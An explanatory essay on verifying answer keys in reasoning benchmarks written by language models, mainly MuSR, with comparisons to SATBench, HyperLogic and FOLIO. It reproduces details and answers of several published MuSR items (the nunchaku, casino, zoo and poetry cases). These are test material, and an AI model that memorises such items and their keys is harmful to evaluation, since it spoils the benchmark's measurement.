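# Checking the integrity of reasoning benchmarks written by language models

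## How language models write test problems, and how MuSR does it

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called items, on which researchers compare AI systems. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into inputs, expected outputs, and a function that scores a system's outputs against the expected ones. In a reasoning benchmark, an item is usually a text, a question about it, and a short list of answer choices, one of which the benchmark's makers have recorded as correct. The recorded answers form the answer key, and a system's accuracy is the share of items on which its choice matches the key.

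People used to write the test items, but large language models, the same kind of system that takes the tests, now write many of them. An early example that researchers still run is MuSR (Multistep Soft Reasoning). Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write its 756 items: 250 murder mysteries, 256 stories about people who move objects around, and 250 stories in which a manager must assign staff to tasks.

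An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing chance accuracy, the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% when every item has two choices and 33.3% when it has three. GPT-4 itself picked the recorded murderer in 80.4% of the mysteries, each of which has two suspects. If we crudely assume that it either worked out the answer or guessed at random, it worked out about 61% of the mysteries and guessed half of the rest correctly. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 48.8%. Random guessing on 250 two-choice items would score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of attempts, so Llama 2's score is no evidence of reasoning.

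All of this arithmetic assumes that the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong on an item, a model loses the point by reasoning well and may gain it by reasoning badly.

### Why developers let models write the items

The obvious reason to have language models write test problems is to save time and labor. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) lists shorter development time and the scarcity of expert-written material among the reasons to generate items, but also raises concerns about their quality, their validity and the biases they may inherit from the model. Automation has since gone further, and *EvalBuilder* (2026) describes AI agents building whole benchmarks as cheap stand-ins for expensive evaluations, in the hope of reducing the human effort needed to design them.

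Old tests also stop separating the best models from one another, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap in score between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute exp(−R²). A value near 1 means the gap is small enough to be noise. They class 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the benchmarks scored in that range.

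The count is less reliable than the ranking behind it. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. If the leader scores 90% and the fifth model 84% on a 250-item test, their formula gives 0.78, which is high saturation, while using the full 250 gives 0.02. In their own sensitivity check, using the full number of items kept the benchmarks in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band. Still, benchmark age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in their joint analysis, which is reason enough to want a supply of new items.

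Benchmark saturation is not yet a reason to want new items from a language model. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. Fully synthetic benchmarks also showed low saturation, but they are recent, and nobody knows yet whether it will stay low.

Another problem is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, where most benchmarks can be found. Chen and colleagues also count a light paraphrase of an item as contamination, though they note that others dispute this. Benchmark makers have tried withholding the answers, encrypting the files, and adding unique marker strings so that developers can find and remove the test data. The marker strings work only if developers look for them, and withholding the answers makes it harder for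 outsiders to check the test. Writing new items after a model has finished training avoids both problems.

Sprague and colleagues argue for synthetic items over human-written ones, such as the 191 mysteries that Del and Fishel collected from a puzzle website for *True Detective*. If future models solve those mysteries, they argue, someone must find more, at a cost, whereas a generator can produce longer stories with harder reasoning on demand. Generating a fresh batch also makes leaked items matter less. And because their method fixes the logic of a problem before generating any prose, it can produce problems that the generator itself could not solve from the finished story.

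Test problems written by people may also be unfair. On average, only 47% of people solve a *True Detective* puzzle, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether the puzzles are hard or some of them are unfair.

The argument about leaked items holds only for people who regenerate the benchmark. The version of MuSR in Inspect Evals, a library of tests that the UK government publishes, still has 250, 256 and 250 items, the same counts as the original release. Used this way, MuSR is as static as any collection written by people. Even regeneration may not fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues warn that public data made from fixed rules can give models practice on problems of the same form, and MuSR's stories are all built from three fixed templates.

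Sprague and colleagues themselves note that the items are valid only "as long as the underlying information is faithfully preserved in the narrative". *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) finds that researchers concentrate on methods of generating data and pay limited attention to the quality of the results. LatestEval is a reading test that language models write from recent news and similar texts. Chen and colleagues report that human annotators found about 10% of its items unfaithful to their source or impossible to answer.

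### One prompt, filters, or hidden facts

The simplest way to generate an item is with a single prompt. A developer asks a model to write a murder mystery with two suspects and name the culprit, or gives it an old item and asks for a new one in the same style. The model writes both the problem and the answer key, with no outside check on either. Sprague and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and got short, similar stories, some with spurious solutions.

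A developer can filter problems by generating many candidates and discarding those that fail a check. This works best when a machine can run the answer. *InfoSynth* (2026), a method for producing programming problems, executes code as part of its pipeline, which exposes solutions that crash or fail their unit tests. A mystery story can't be executed, so it has to be filtered by a search for forbidden words or a check by another language model, and either one removes only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

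The remaining method reverses the order: the developer fixes the facts, computes the answer from them, and only then produces a text that contains the facts in disguise. DyVal, one of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues survey, does this without using a language model to write the text. Its code generates a random graph of linked values, turns the graph into sentences by fixed rules, and adds a question about the value at the root. Because the same rules produce every sentence, the answer key is correct as long as the code is.

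The drawback is stilted text. Sprague and colleagues complain that many earlier reasoning datasets are too artificial and that rule-based programs alone can solve many of them. They wanted one test that combined natural prose, multi-step reasoning, and a need for common sense. So MuSR keeps the computed key but uses GPT-4 to write the text. This makes the prose natural, but there is no longer a guarantee that it matches the facts.

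### From gold facts to a story

Each MuSR item starts from a small set of gold facts, F, and a program, Φ. Given F and a question q, the program returns the answer a, written Φ(F, q) = a, and that answer goes into the key. In a mystery, F holds statements such as "Mackenzie has a means", and Φ returns the suspect with the full set of incriminating facts. Sprague and colleagues also draw a second set of facts (the victim, the weapon, the crime scene, each suspect's occupation), partly from prepared lists and partly from a language model. These facts add variety to the 250 mysteries without changing the answers.

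If a story stated the gold facts outright, a model would only have to find the right sentences. GPT-4 therefore breaks each gold fact into evidence for it. This produces a reasoning tree, in which each statement should follow from the ones directly below it. At each step, GPT-4 receives the scenario, the tree so far and one statement to support. It normally returns two statements that could appear in a story and one commonsense fact, which is an assumption most people would accept and the story leaves out. It then does the same for the new statements until the tree reaches a set depth.

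One example is the published tree for Mackenzie, a suspect in a case where someone kills a man with nunchaku at a bungee-jumping site. "Mackenzie has a means" is supported by two claims, that he is skilled with nunchaku and that he owns some. The ownership claim follows from "Nunchaku were found in Mackenzie's house" and "Mackenzie was seen purchasing nunchaku", together with the unstated rule that a person seen buying a weapon, and later found to have it, owns it. In the full tree, GPT-4 expands three gold facts about Mackenzie into twelve leaf facts, the statements at the bottom that the story must contain, and nine commonsense facts that the reader must supply.

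Deeper trees would make harder items, but GPT-4 often failed to produce facts complex enough to break down again. Sprague and colleagues found that trees of depth one or two gave the best level of detail for a narrative.

MuSR uses validators, automatic rules that reject generated statements, to prevent shortcuts while the tree is being built. They are often plain keyword searches. When GPT-4 is building the case that a suspect had the means, the validator rejects any step that mentions motive, opportunity or the crime scene. In the object stories, it rejects any step that names one of the key objects or places. The team stories have no validators. After a failure, the program asks GPT-4 again, up to three times. If no attempt passes, it prunes the branch, and the statement that GPT-4 was trying to support becomes a leaf fact. The story must then state directly what the reader was supposed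 to infer, so a pruned item is easier than the depth of its tree would suggest.

The last step is to write the story from the leaf facts. When GPT-4 was given all of them at once, it tended to summarise and leave some out. Sprague and colleagues therefore use a method they call chaptering, which splits the facts by answer choice, so that in a mystery each suspect gets a separate chapter, and joins the chapters afterwards. Their prompt for a chapter requires every listed fact and forbids GPT-4 to mention means, motive or opportunity, to point out anything suspicious or to draw connections. For the mysteries, GPT-4 then checks the leaf facts one by one and rewrites the story if it does not support a fact. GPT-4 writes the object stories one move at a time, following each move with a paragraph on what everyone else was doing at that moment. It writes each team story from a single list of facts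 and then rewrites the introduction.

### The rule in each domain

| Domain | Items | What F contains | Maximum tree depth | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 250 | Three facts about each of two suspects | 4 | 50.0% |
| Object placements | 256 | Three moves of two objects, and who saw each move | 3 | 24.6% |
| Team allocation | 250 | Six skill scores and three teamwork scores | 2 | 33.3% |

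In a murder mystery, the murderer is the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect has two of these, chosen at random, plus one "suspicious fact" that has no bearing on the crime. Ana, the innocent suspect in the nunchaku case, had an opportunity and a motive, and her suspicious fact is that she keeps her car obsessively clean. Sprague and colleagues then make a partner for each mystery by switching the murderer. Most of the trees carry over, so GPT-4 has to prove only two new facts. The 250 mysteries are therefore not all independent. If every one has its partner in the set, there are about 125 underlying cases.

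The object stories test whether a reader can keep track of what someone else believes. Three people know where two objects are at the start. The objects then move three times in all, so one of them moves twice. Each bystander sees a given move with probability 0.33. The question is where a certain person would look for a certain object. Under Sprague and colleagues' rule, the answer is the last place that person saw the object move to, or its starting place if they never saw it move.

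That rule is not quite enough for the paper's first example. Danny, a studio assistant, doesn't see a colleague move some earphones from the recording booth to the producer's desk, because a visitor is talking to him and blocking his view. Later he carries a notebook to the same desk and notices the earphones there. Because he never saw them move, the rule as stated implies that he would look for them in the booth, but any sensible reader would expect him to look on the desk. The tree records this sighting as a separate fact, and the program has to count it along with the moves to produce the right answer key.

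Team allocation is a small optimisation problem in which three people are assigned to two tasks, so two of them must share a task. Each person has a skill score of 0, 1 or 2 for each task, and each pair has a teamwork score on the same scale. The value of an assignment is the sum of each person's skill score for their assigned task, plus the teamwork score of the pair that shares a task. Φ returns the assignment with the highest value, and Sprague and colleagues keep only problems in which that value is at least 2 higher than the value of any other assignment.

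One published item is set in a zoo that needs an animal caretaker and exhibit cleaners. Olivia, Alex and Mia all score 0 with animals. At cleaning, Mia scores 2, Alex 1 and Olivia 0. Alex and Mia get along acceptably (1), and Olivia gets along with neither of them (0). Assigning Olivia to the animals and the other two to the exhibits scores 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The total is 2 with Alex on the animals and 1 with Mia on them. The answer choices omit the three assignments that put two people on animal care, but this doesn't change the best answer, since none of those scores more than 2.

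### What the program does not secure

For a benchmark like this to compare models fairly, four things have to be true of the text that the models receive:

- The key is correct: the recorded answer follows from the finished text and common sense.
- Only one answer is defensible: a careful reader could not make a good case from the text for another choice.
- Nothing leaks: no feature of the item reveals the answer to someone who skips the reasoning.
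- The test is independent of its generator: the model that wrote the items gains no extra score from having written them.

Φ does not guarantee even the first two, although it computed the key and found exactly one answer. It works on F, while the model under test sees a story of several hundred words instead. GPT-4 produced that story from F in two steps. It wrote leaf facts, which had to support the gold facts, and then a story, which had to convey the leaf facts. An error in either step can leave the key unsupported while Φ still returns the same answer.

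Both kinds of error occur in the published material. In a mystery set in a casino, the tree derives the claim that a suspect named Harry was there at the time of the murder from two leaf facts: witnesses saw him arguing with the victim earlier that night, and he owed the victim money. Neither fact places him in the casino when the murder happened. The keyword validators could not catch this because they check for forbidden words, not whether a conclusion follows. The steps get worse with a weaker generator. When Sprague and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write mysteries, their workflow accepted a tree that used one woman's life insurance and another's job as a police officer as evidence that the two were alone in a kitchen.

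The zoo story shows the other failure. Its tree has two leaf facts about Alex's middling talent for cleaning, and the story leaves out both. The answer key is still correct, because the recorded assignment scores highest whatever cleaning score from 0 to 2 a reader gives Alex, though its lead can shrink to one point. A mystery has no such margin, because exactly one more fact counts against the murderer than against the innocent suspect.

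That thin lead also means that a story can have more than one defensible answer even when F has only one. The innocent suspect is innocent because F lacks a third incriminating fact, and the story conveys this only by leaving that fact out. Sprague and colleagues considered adding explicit denials, such as a statement that a suspect had no motive, but decided against it because these often made the mysteries too easy. GPT-4 also adds details of the setting as it writes, and these can incriminate a suspect. In the casino mystery, the innocent suspect is Rosemary, a chef who collects the type of weapon that killed the victim and who has threatened him. F gives her no opportunity, but in the story the detective interviews her in a restaurant kitchen and then walks out "onto the casino floor". This suggests that she works in the building where the murder took place, so a careful reader could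 conclude that she had means, motive and opportunity. The question that goes with each mystery allows for such cases by telling the model to make an educated guess if both suspects seem to qualify.

The program can cause a leak even when its logic is correct. F assigns the murderer three incriminating facts, and if the innocent suspect had only two, the murderer's chapter would tend to be longer. Sprague and colleagues noticed that the murderer was described at greater length and more explicitly, and they added the suspicious facts largely to counter this bias. Φ would not reveal any other such pattern, because it has no access to chapter lengths, word choice or anything else about the prose.

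The program can do least to make the items independent of the model that generated them. GPT-4 wrote the evidence and the stories, and it also supplied the commonsense assumptions, such as that a man seen buying a weapon owns it, or that people who clean something obsessively usually have something to hide. A model that tends to make the same inferences may follow these links more easily than an equally capable model that doesn't. Sprague and colleagues point out that GPT-4 cannot reliably solve the items it wrote, but the items could still be harder for an equally good model from another developer.

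## Whether the story supports the recorded answer

An answer key is correct if the recorded answer follows from the story as written, together with assumptions most readers share. An answer that follows only from the gold facts is unsupported, even if a program computed it correctly from those facts.

Sprague and colleagues don't set out their case for MuSR's keys step by step, but it needs four premises:

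1. The program Φ applies the same rule that the question describes.
2. Each step of the reasoning tree is a good inference, so the leaf facts and common sense together establish the gold facts.
3. The story contains the leaf facts.
4. The story adds nothing that overturns them.

If all four premises hold, a careful reader can work back from the story to the leaf facts, from there to the gold facts, and finally to the answer. The fourth premise is needed because new information can overturn a common-sense inference, although it can never cancel a proof in strict logic. For example, a man who bought a weapon and keeps it at home presumably owns it, but a reader would drop that conclusion on learning that he was minding it for a friend.

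A key can also be right when a premise fails, because other evidence may support the same fact. A failed premise therefore removes a reason to trust the key but doesn't show that the key is wrong.

### The rule in the program and the rule in the question

Premise 1 is the safest of the four, because the rules are short and a program applies them the same way every time. The remaining danger is that Φ doesn't match the question. In team allocation, the prompt includes a warning that when one of two people sharing a task is bad at it, the other's skill may not help unless they work well together. Φ has no such rule and only adds the scores. Both rules pick the same assignment in the two team items that Sprague and colleagues print in full, but the researchers describe no step that would catch an item where the rules pick different assignments.

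One of those two items also breaks Sprague and colleagues' stated rule that the best assignment must lead by at least two points. In the item, Rachel, David and Lily must be split between reciting and scoring at a poetry event. David is good at scoring (2) and Lily is okay at it (1). Every other skill is bad (0), and all three pairs work badly together (0). The best assignment has Rachel recite while David and Lily score, for a total of 3. Swapping Rachel with Lily gives 2, so the best assignment leads by only one point.

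### Whether each step of the tree follows

The validators don't test premise 2. Many only search for forbidden words. Another uses a GPT model to check whether the evidence that a suspect had the means also helps prove a motive or an opportunity, but not whether that evidence establishes the means. Sprague and colleagues found the commonsense facts very sensible on inspection but didn't measure this separately. They relied on an end-to-end test, in which people solved a sample of the items and mostly reached the recorded answers.

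The clearest evidence of the flaws that can remain comes from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model. Sprague and colleagues had it write 50 murder mysteries. They edited the prompts, added more detailed instructions for revising its output, and allowed more retries, but many of the trees still had major flaws. In the tree that places two women alone in a kitchen, the life insurance and the police job are linked to that conclusion only by the commonsense fact that being alone with an insured victim provides an opportunity for murder. This assumes the women were alone, which the step was supposed to prove, and the insurance could at most suggest a motive.

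Such flaws barely showed in the scores. GPT-4 picked the recorded murderer in 80.0% of the mysteries GPT-3.5 wrote and 80.4% of those in MuSR, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.0% and 61.6%, respectively. With a solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 did worse on GPT-3.5's set (76.0% against 86.0%), but the ten-point gap could be due to chance, since one set has only 50 items. A story with a bad inference can still have an incriminating sentence in the right suspect's chapter, which may be why models find the murderer without a valid chain of reasoning to follow.

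GPT-4's own trees are better, but many of their commonsense facts are too weak to support their conclusions. Mackenzie, the murderer in the nunchaku case, counts as highly skilled because he practises and people who practise "can become highly skilled", which is also true of people who practise for years and stay mediocre. Separate trees can also contradict each other. In the case against Ana, records show no one else at the bungee-jumping site that day, but in the case against Mackenzie, witnesses saw him there during the murder. The story repeats what the records show and then has Mackenzie admit that he was there.

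People write invalid steps too. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, studied P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in which people wrote out their reasoning and cited the premises behind each step. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and the automated solver Z3 tested whether each one followed from its cited premises. Of the 1,305 steps, 230 (17.6%) did not. For 191 of those, the step did follow from the problem's full set of premises, so the fault lay in the citations. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and traced 21 to bad reasoning, 11 to the translation and 7 to errors in the dataset.

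One of the 21 starts from the statement that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the twelfth century. The writer concludes that it is neither, which does not follow. The mistake is easy to miss because the song surely is neither.

Confirmed reasoning errors therefore make up only about 1.6% of the steps that Z3 checked. This is encouraging for human writers, but it is little evidence about MuSR, because MuSR's steps depend on unstated assumptions about how people behave, while P-FOLIO's are meant to be strict deductions from stated premises. Z3 can't check MuSR's steps until somebody writes those assumptions down as exact rules, and a rule that says only that something "can" happen would not be enough to prove a conclusion.

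### Whether the facts reach the story

Sprague and colleagues measured only premise 3 directly. Their measure, fact recall, is the share of leaf facts that the finished story supports, as judged by GPT-4 for each fact. They used 25 items per domain and compared the full method with several reduced versions. They also recorded how often GPT-4 solved the items. All figures below are percentages.

| Version | Mysteries: recall | Mysteries: accuracy | Objects: recall | Objects: accuracy | Teams: recall | Teams: accuracy |
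|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | – | 76 | – | 64 | – | 80 |
| Single prompt with varied details | – | 60 | – | 39 | – | 84 |
| Trees, without chapters or validators | 67 | 60 | 83 | 78 | – | – |
| Trees and chapters, without validators | 93 | 60 | 82 | 65 | – | – |
| Full method | 95 | 84 | 87 | 58 | 81 | 68 |

The single-prompt versions have no trees, so they have no leaf facts to recall. In the mysteries, writing in chapters accounts for most of the gain in recall, raising it from 67% to 93% (the paper's text gives 62% instead of 67%). In the object stories, writing in chapters barely changes recall.

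All the recall figures come from GPT-4 judging stories that GPT-4 wrote, and Sprague and colleagues give no error rate for the judge. GPT-4 had also already rewritten the mysteries in which it found a fact missing, so the 95% figure partly measures how often GPT-4 agreed with its own earlier verdicts.

Even if the 95% figure is accurate, a story may well be missing a fact, because each story has many. The nunchaku mystery has 24 leaf facts, the object story about earphones in a recording studio has 19, and the team story about a zoo has 18. Suppose that each fact is preserved independently at the average rate for its domain. The chance that a story with that many facts keeps them all is then 0.95²⁴, or 29%, for the mystery; 0.87¹⁹, or 7%, for the object story; and 0.81¹⁸, or 2%, for the team story.

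Omissions probably cluster in the worst stories, which would leave more of the others intact. Either way, the average at these lengths is about one missing fact per mystery, two or three per object story, and three or four per team story.

Every one of those losses would be serious if GPT-4 had followed the prompts for the object and team trees, which require each fact to be crucial: "If one fact is missing, the conclusion should not be entailed." Fortunately, GPT-4 often included redundant facts, so the story can still support the recorded answer when one is missing. In the zoo story, Olivia is afraid of wild animals after a bad experience with a chimp, which alone is a good reason to keep her away from animal care. The tree's other fact, that she avoids the animal exhibits when she visits, hardly matters.

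### Why accuracy can't measure faults

Sprague and colleagues also treat GPT-4's accuracy in this experiment as evidence about quality. They say that low accuracy usually means the items are ambiguous or unsolvable. By that measure the validators improved the mysteries, since accuracy was 84% with them and 60% without them. These percentages represent 21 and 15 correct answers out of 25. If the two versions were equally solvable, a gap at least this large would still appear about 11% of the time.

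The same reading leads to the opposite conclusion for the object stories, where the full method scores 58%, compared with 65% without validators and 78% without validators or chapters. A more plausible explanation is that the validators made these items harder. They stop the supporting facts from naming the key objects and places, and such facts could have given the answer away. But if this explanation is right, a low score can't be treated as a sign of faulty items without further evidence.

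The underlying trouble is that accuracy mixes two quantities. Let f be the share of faulty items, s the model's success rate on sound items, and g the rate at which it matches the key on faulty ones. Then:

accuracy = (1 − f)s + fg

Suppose a model guesses at random on faulty mysteries, so g is 0.5. An accuracy of 60% could then mean that none of the mysteries are faulty and the model solves 60% of them, or that 80% are faulty and the model solves all the rest.

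One way to separate errors caused by difficulty from errors caused by stories that don't support the recorded answer is to change the solver and keep the items. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on the team items from 68.4% to 88.4%. Since the items were the same, most of the original shortfall must have come from difficulty.

A stronger model's accuracy also gives a rough upper limit on the share of faulty items. If the model were perfect on sound items, f would equal (1 − accuracy)/(1 − g), and any errors it makes on sound items mean the true share is smaller. In *ABACUS*, Wang and Zang (2026) ran Kimi K3, a recent model from Moonshot AI, on about 200 items from each domain. It scored 84.5% on the mysteries, 82.7% on the object stories and 86.0% on the team items. If it guesses at random on faulty items, at most about 31% of the mysteries, 23% of the object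 stories and 21% of the team items are faulty.

Wang and Zang's own system gives a tighter limit for the team items. Kimi K3 writes, once per task, a set of questions about any story and a program that combines the answers. A small model then answers those questions for each new story. In the mysteries, for instance, the program combines judgments of means, motive and opportunity for each of two suspects. This comes close to recovering the gold facts from the finished story and applying Φ to them, so it tests premises 2, 3 and 4 together.

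Wang and Zang's system matched the key on 94.7% of the team items, which lowers the ceiling for those items to about 8%. Sprague and colleagues had tried a similar method in 2023, using GPT-4 to read the skill and teamwork scores off each story and write a program to add them up. Without a solved example, it reached only 77.2%, and since the program did the addition, most of its errors came from misreading the stories. Wang and Zang's system matched the key less often on the mysteries (86.7%) and the object stories (70.4%). Kimi K3 scored higher on the object stories, which suggests that many of the mismatches there were the system's errors rather than errors in the key.

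These ceilings are loose. Wang and Zang gave Kimi K3 a set of 20 solved items per domain to design its programs from, so the programs may exploit patterns specific to the generator as well as the intended rule. Items that reveal their own answers also raise g, and a higher g allows more faulty items at the same accuracy.

### The zoo item with a fact missing

Recomputing the answer without a lost fact is a more direct way to study it. Sprague and colleagues don't do this, but their published scores make it easy. In the zoo story, GPT-4 left out both facts about Alex's cleaning skill, despite instructions to include every fact, so a reader can't tell whether his cleaning score, x, should be 0, 1 or 2.

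| Assignment | Total from the gold facts | Total from the story |
|---|---|---|
| Alex on animals, Mia and Olivia cleaning | 2 | 2 |
| Olivia on animals, Alex and Mia cleaning | 4 | 3 + x |
| Mia on animals, Alex and Olivia cleaning | 1 | x |

The recorded answer is correct for any value of x, with a lead of at least 1. If the story also lacked the facts about how well Alex and Mia get along, their teamwork score would be unknown too. If both unknown scores were 0, the first two assignments would tie at 2.

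The item is closer to a tie than this suggests. In the story, Olivia used to be a school custodian. The tree includes that job only to show that cleaning makes her sneeze, but a reader could take it as relevant experience and rate her acceptable at cleaning instead of bad. If the same reader rates Alex bad for lack of evidence, the first two assignments tie at 3.

A developer could extend this calculation to every item by treating each gold fact in turn as unknown and running Φ with every value it could have. If the answer never changes, the story can omit that fact and still support the recorded answer. If the answer changes or a tie appears, somebody should confirm that the story conveys the fact. The check takes almost no extra work because F and Φ already exist.

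In the zoo item, six of the nine gold facts could each be left out without creating a tie, as long as all the other scores stay in place. The other three are Olivia's cleaning skill, Alex's skill with animals, and how well Olivia and Mia work together. The story gives only half of the support for the last one, because it includes Olivia's criticism of Mia's cleaning but omits Mia's view that Olivia is too passive.

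No single loss can reverse the answer here, because changing one score shifts the lead between two assignments by at most 2, and the lead starts at 2. Such a change could still produce a tie, which a minimum lead of 3 would have prevented. The poetry item is more fragile because its lead is only 1. Its story says that David finds Rachel's work habits too unstructured, but omits her feeling that he doesn't respect her ideas. A reader who concludes that they would make an acceptable team, rather than a bad one, gets a tie at 3.

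The facts that matter differ by domain. In a mystery, omitting any of the three facts about the murderer produces a tie between suspects. In the recording-studio story, the question of where Danny would look for the earphones depends on a single leaf fact, that he glimpsed them on the producer's desk. If the story omitted that fact, the recorded answer would be wrong, but it could omit the other 18 leaf facts without changing the answer. Average recall is therefore not a reliable measure of whether a particular recorded answer is correct.

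### What the story adds

Fact recall also measures only whether the leaf facts are in the story, not whether the rest of the story agrees with them, so there is no figure for premise 4. The prompts given to GPT-4 don't always discourage additions either. The mystery prompt includes an instruction to stick closely to the list of facts, but the main instruction in the team story prompt is to make the story interesting.

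The nunchaku mystery adds a detail that is not in its tree and that weakens the case against Mackenzie, the murderer. The detective finds Mackenzie's nunchaku under a layer of dust and takes this as a sign that they are no longer a favourite possession. The dust makes them an unlikely weapon for a recent murder, and it fits poorly with security footage of Mackenzie buying nunchaku only a week before. The story still supports the recorded answer because the question defines means as access to the weapon, which Mackenzie had.

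Additions can also strengthen the case against an innocent suspect, as the casino mystery does by suggesting that the chef works in the building. A recall check would give either story full marks if it contained all the leaf facts. To catch such problems, a developer has to start from the finished text and check it against the facts.

### What a solver can certify

Some developers start from problems with exact rules, which lets them use a formal solver, a program that searches the possible solutions systematically and can prove that none exists or that there is only one. For example, *SymStep* (2026), a method for verifying logical reasoning one step at a time, comes with a test set of 14 logic-grid puzzles. While the set was being built, an automatic uniqueness check found two puzzles that each had two valid solutions.

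A solver can therefore certify the hidden problem but not the prose, because it works on formulas. A person or a language model has to translate between the formulas and the sentences, so any guarantee about the answer depends on how faithful that translation is.

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested both the problem and its translation into a story. Each of its 2,100 puzzles starts as a random formula over true-or-false variables, and a solver determines whether any combination of values makes the whole formula true. A language model such as GPT-4o then invents a setting, gives each variable a meaning such as "Alice performs in jazz", and turns each clause of the formula into a condition. The puzzle asks whether all the conditions can hold at once, and the solver's result is the recorded answer. Because each condition restates one clause, this design has no commonsense steps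 that could go wrong.

Two automatic checks follow. GPT-4o compares the conditions with the formula, and Wei and colleagues discard the puzzle if any are missing, extra or inaccurate. A language model then translates the conditions back into a formula, and the puzzle stays in the set only if the solver gives the same verdict as before.

The second check compares only verdicts, which very different formulas can share. A mistranslation that leaves the verdict unchanged also leaves the key correct, because the key records only the verdict. The more serious weakness is that there are only two verdicts, so a garbled back-translation will often match the key by chance.

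Wei and colleagues then checked a sample of 100 puzzles by hand. The settings and variable meanings were all correct, and the translation of clauses was 97% accurate. In one faulty case, the formula required Dr. Brown to have project 1 if he has project 0, but the story required him to have project 1 if he does *not* have project 0. If another condition barred him from both projects, the formula might still have a solution while the story had none.

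It isn't clear whether the 97% refers to puzzles or clauses. If three puzzles in 100 contain an error, the rate across the whole set is probably between 1% and 8%. If 3% of clauses are wrong, then with an average of 20.6 clauses per puzzle, about 53% of puzzles are free of errors.

Recent scores suggest that few of the keys are wrong in either case. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese-language logic benchmark from Fudan University and Tencent, compares three frontier models on 200 SATBench puzzles, and they scored between 97% and 98%. The models could hardly agree with the keys so often if many keys were wrong, unless they had seen the answers in training. When Wei and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025, the best model scored 78.0% on the hardest puzzles, and most of its failures now look like the result of difficult puzzles rather than wrong keys.

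Translations from sentences into formulas are wrong much more often. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic check 275 entries from FOLIO, the source of P-FOLIO's problems, and 100 from MALLS, whose sentences and formulas GPT-4 wrote. They found incorrect formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. The MALLS entries came from a portion that the dataset's makers had said was checked by humans.

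Such errors make it hard to interpret a mismatch between a solver's result and the recorded answer. When Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on FOLIO's original formulas, its result differed from the recorded answer 18% of the time, but they needed to correct only 8.4% of the answers. More than half of the mismatches must therefore have had another cause, which they say was mostly the faulty formulas. A step can also pass the solver's test even though its translation is wrong. Ansari and Liza compared the translations of 50 steps that had passed Z3's test with the original sentences. Four were unfaithful, and one of those could have let an invalid step pass.

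*HyperLogic* checks the translation more thoroughly. Two AI agents, built on models from different companies, independently translate each finished puzzle into formal rules, from which solvers compute the answers. Because both agents may have misread the same sentence, an automatic checker also removes one rule at a time and examines the situations that this newly allows. If the text permits one of them, the rule was too strict. The checker also looks for situations that the formal rules allow but the text forbids, which would mean a rule is missing. A human logic expert reviews the evidence, and the developers release only puzzles for which the two corrected translations give the same answers.

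MuSR's developers could use part of this approach. Two models would each extract the gold facts from a finished story, Φ would compute an answer from each set, and a person would read the items where either answer differed from the key. The models might still share a mistaken assumption about what counts as a motive, which a solver would not detect. Wang and Zang's system already does something close to the first half of this, and the person could start with the roughly 13% of mysteries where its answer differs from the key.

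## Whether only one answer is defensible

An item is ambiguous when careful readers can defend more than one answer. Defending an answer means giving an argument from the text and common sense that another careful reader would accept as reasonable. An answer isn't defensible just because some people choose it, since they may have skimmed the text or made a mistake.

A difficult item has only one defensible answer, though it can look ambiguous because readers disagree about it. A reader who has found the answer can usually persuade the others by pointing to a clue they missed. An item with a wrong key may also have only one defensible answer, which the benchmark's makers failed to record. A text that contradicts itself makes an item ambiguous only if the answer depends on which of the conflicting statements the reader believes.

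In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) counted ambiguous items and wrong answer keys separately in HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the best continuation of a short passage. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 items in the validation set. It found more than one correct option in 8.0% of the items and a recorded answer that wasn't the best option in 1.1%. They told Gemini which answer was meant to be correct, so it may have missed some wrong keys, but ambiguity still looks like the more common fault.

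Ambiguous items also distort scores differently from wrong keys. Every model that reasons well loses a point on an item with a wrong key, but only models that choose a different answer from the recorded one lose a point on an ambiguous item. If 8% of a test's items have two defensible answers each, a model that solves everything else could score anywhere from 92% to 100%.

### Assumptions that divide readers

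In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) label a question ambiguous if a reader has to make an implicit assumption to pick an answer. Every MuSR item is ambiguous by that definition, since the items are designed so that the reader has to supply the commonsense facts. A narrower definition works better here, in which an item is ambiguous only if reasonable readers could make different assumptions that lead to different answers. Almost everyone would assume that a man who bought a weapon and keeps it at home owns it, but fewer would agree that a woman deep in conversation can't notice a colleague walking past with a book.

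A developer could remove all such judgement calls by stating every inference in the story, but the test would then no longer measure common sense. Developers can realistically aim to keep the assumptions that nearly all readers share and remove those that readers disagree about, and the only sure way to tell the two apart is to ask people.

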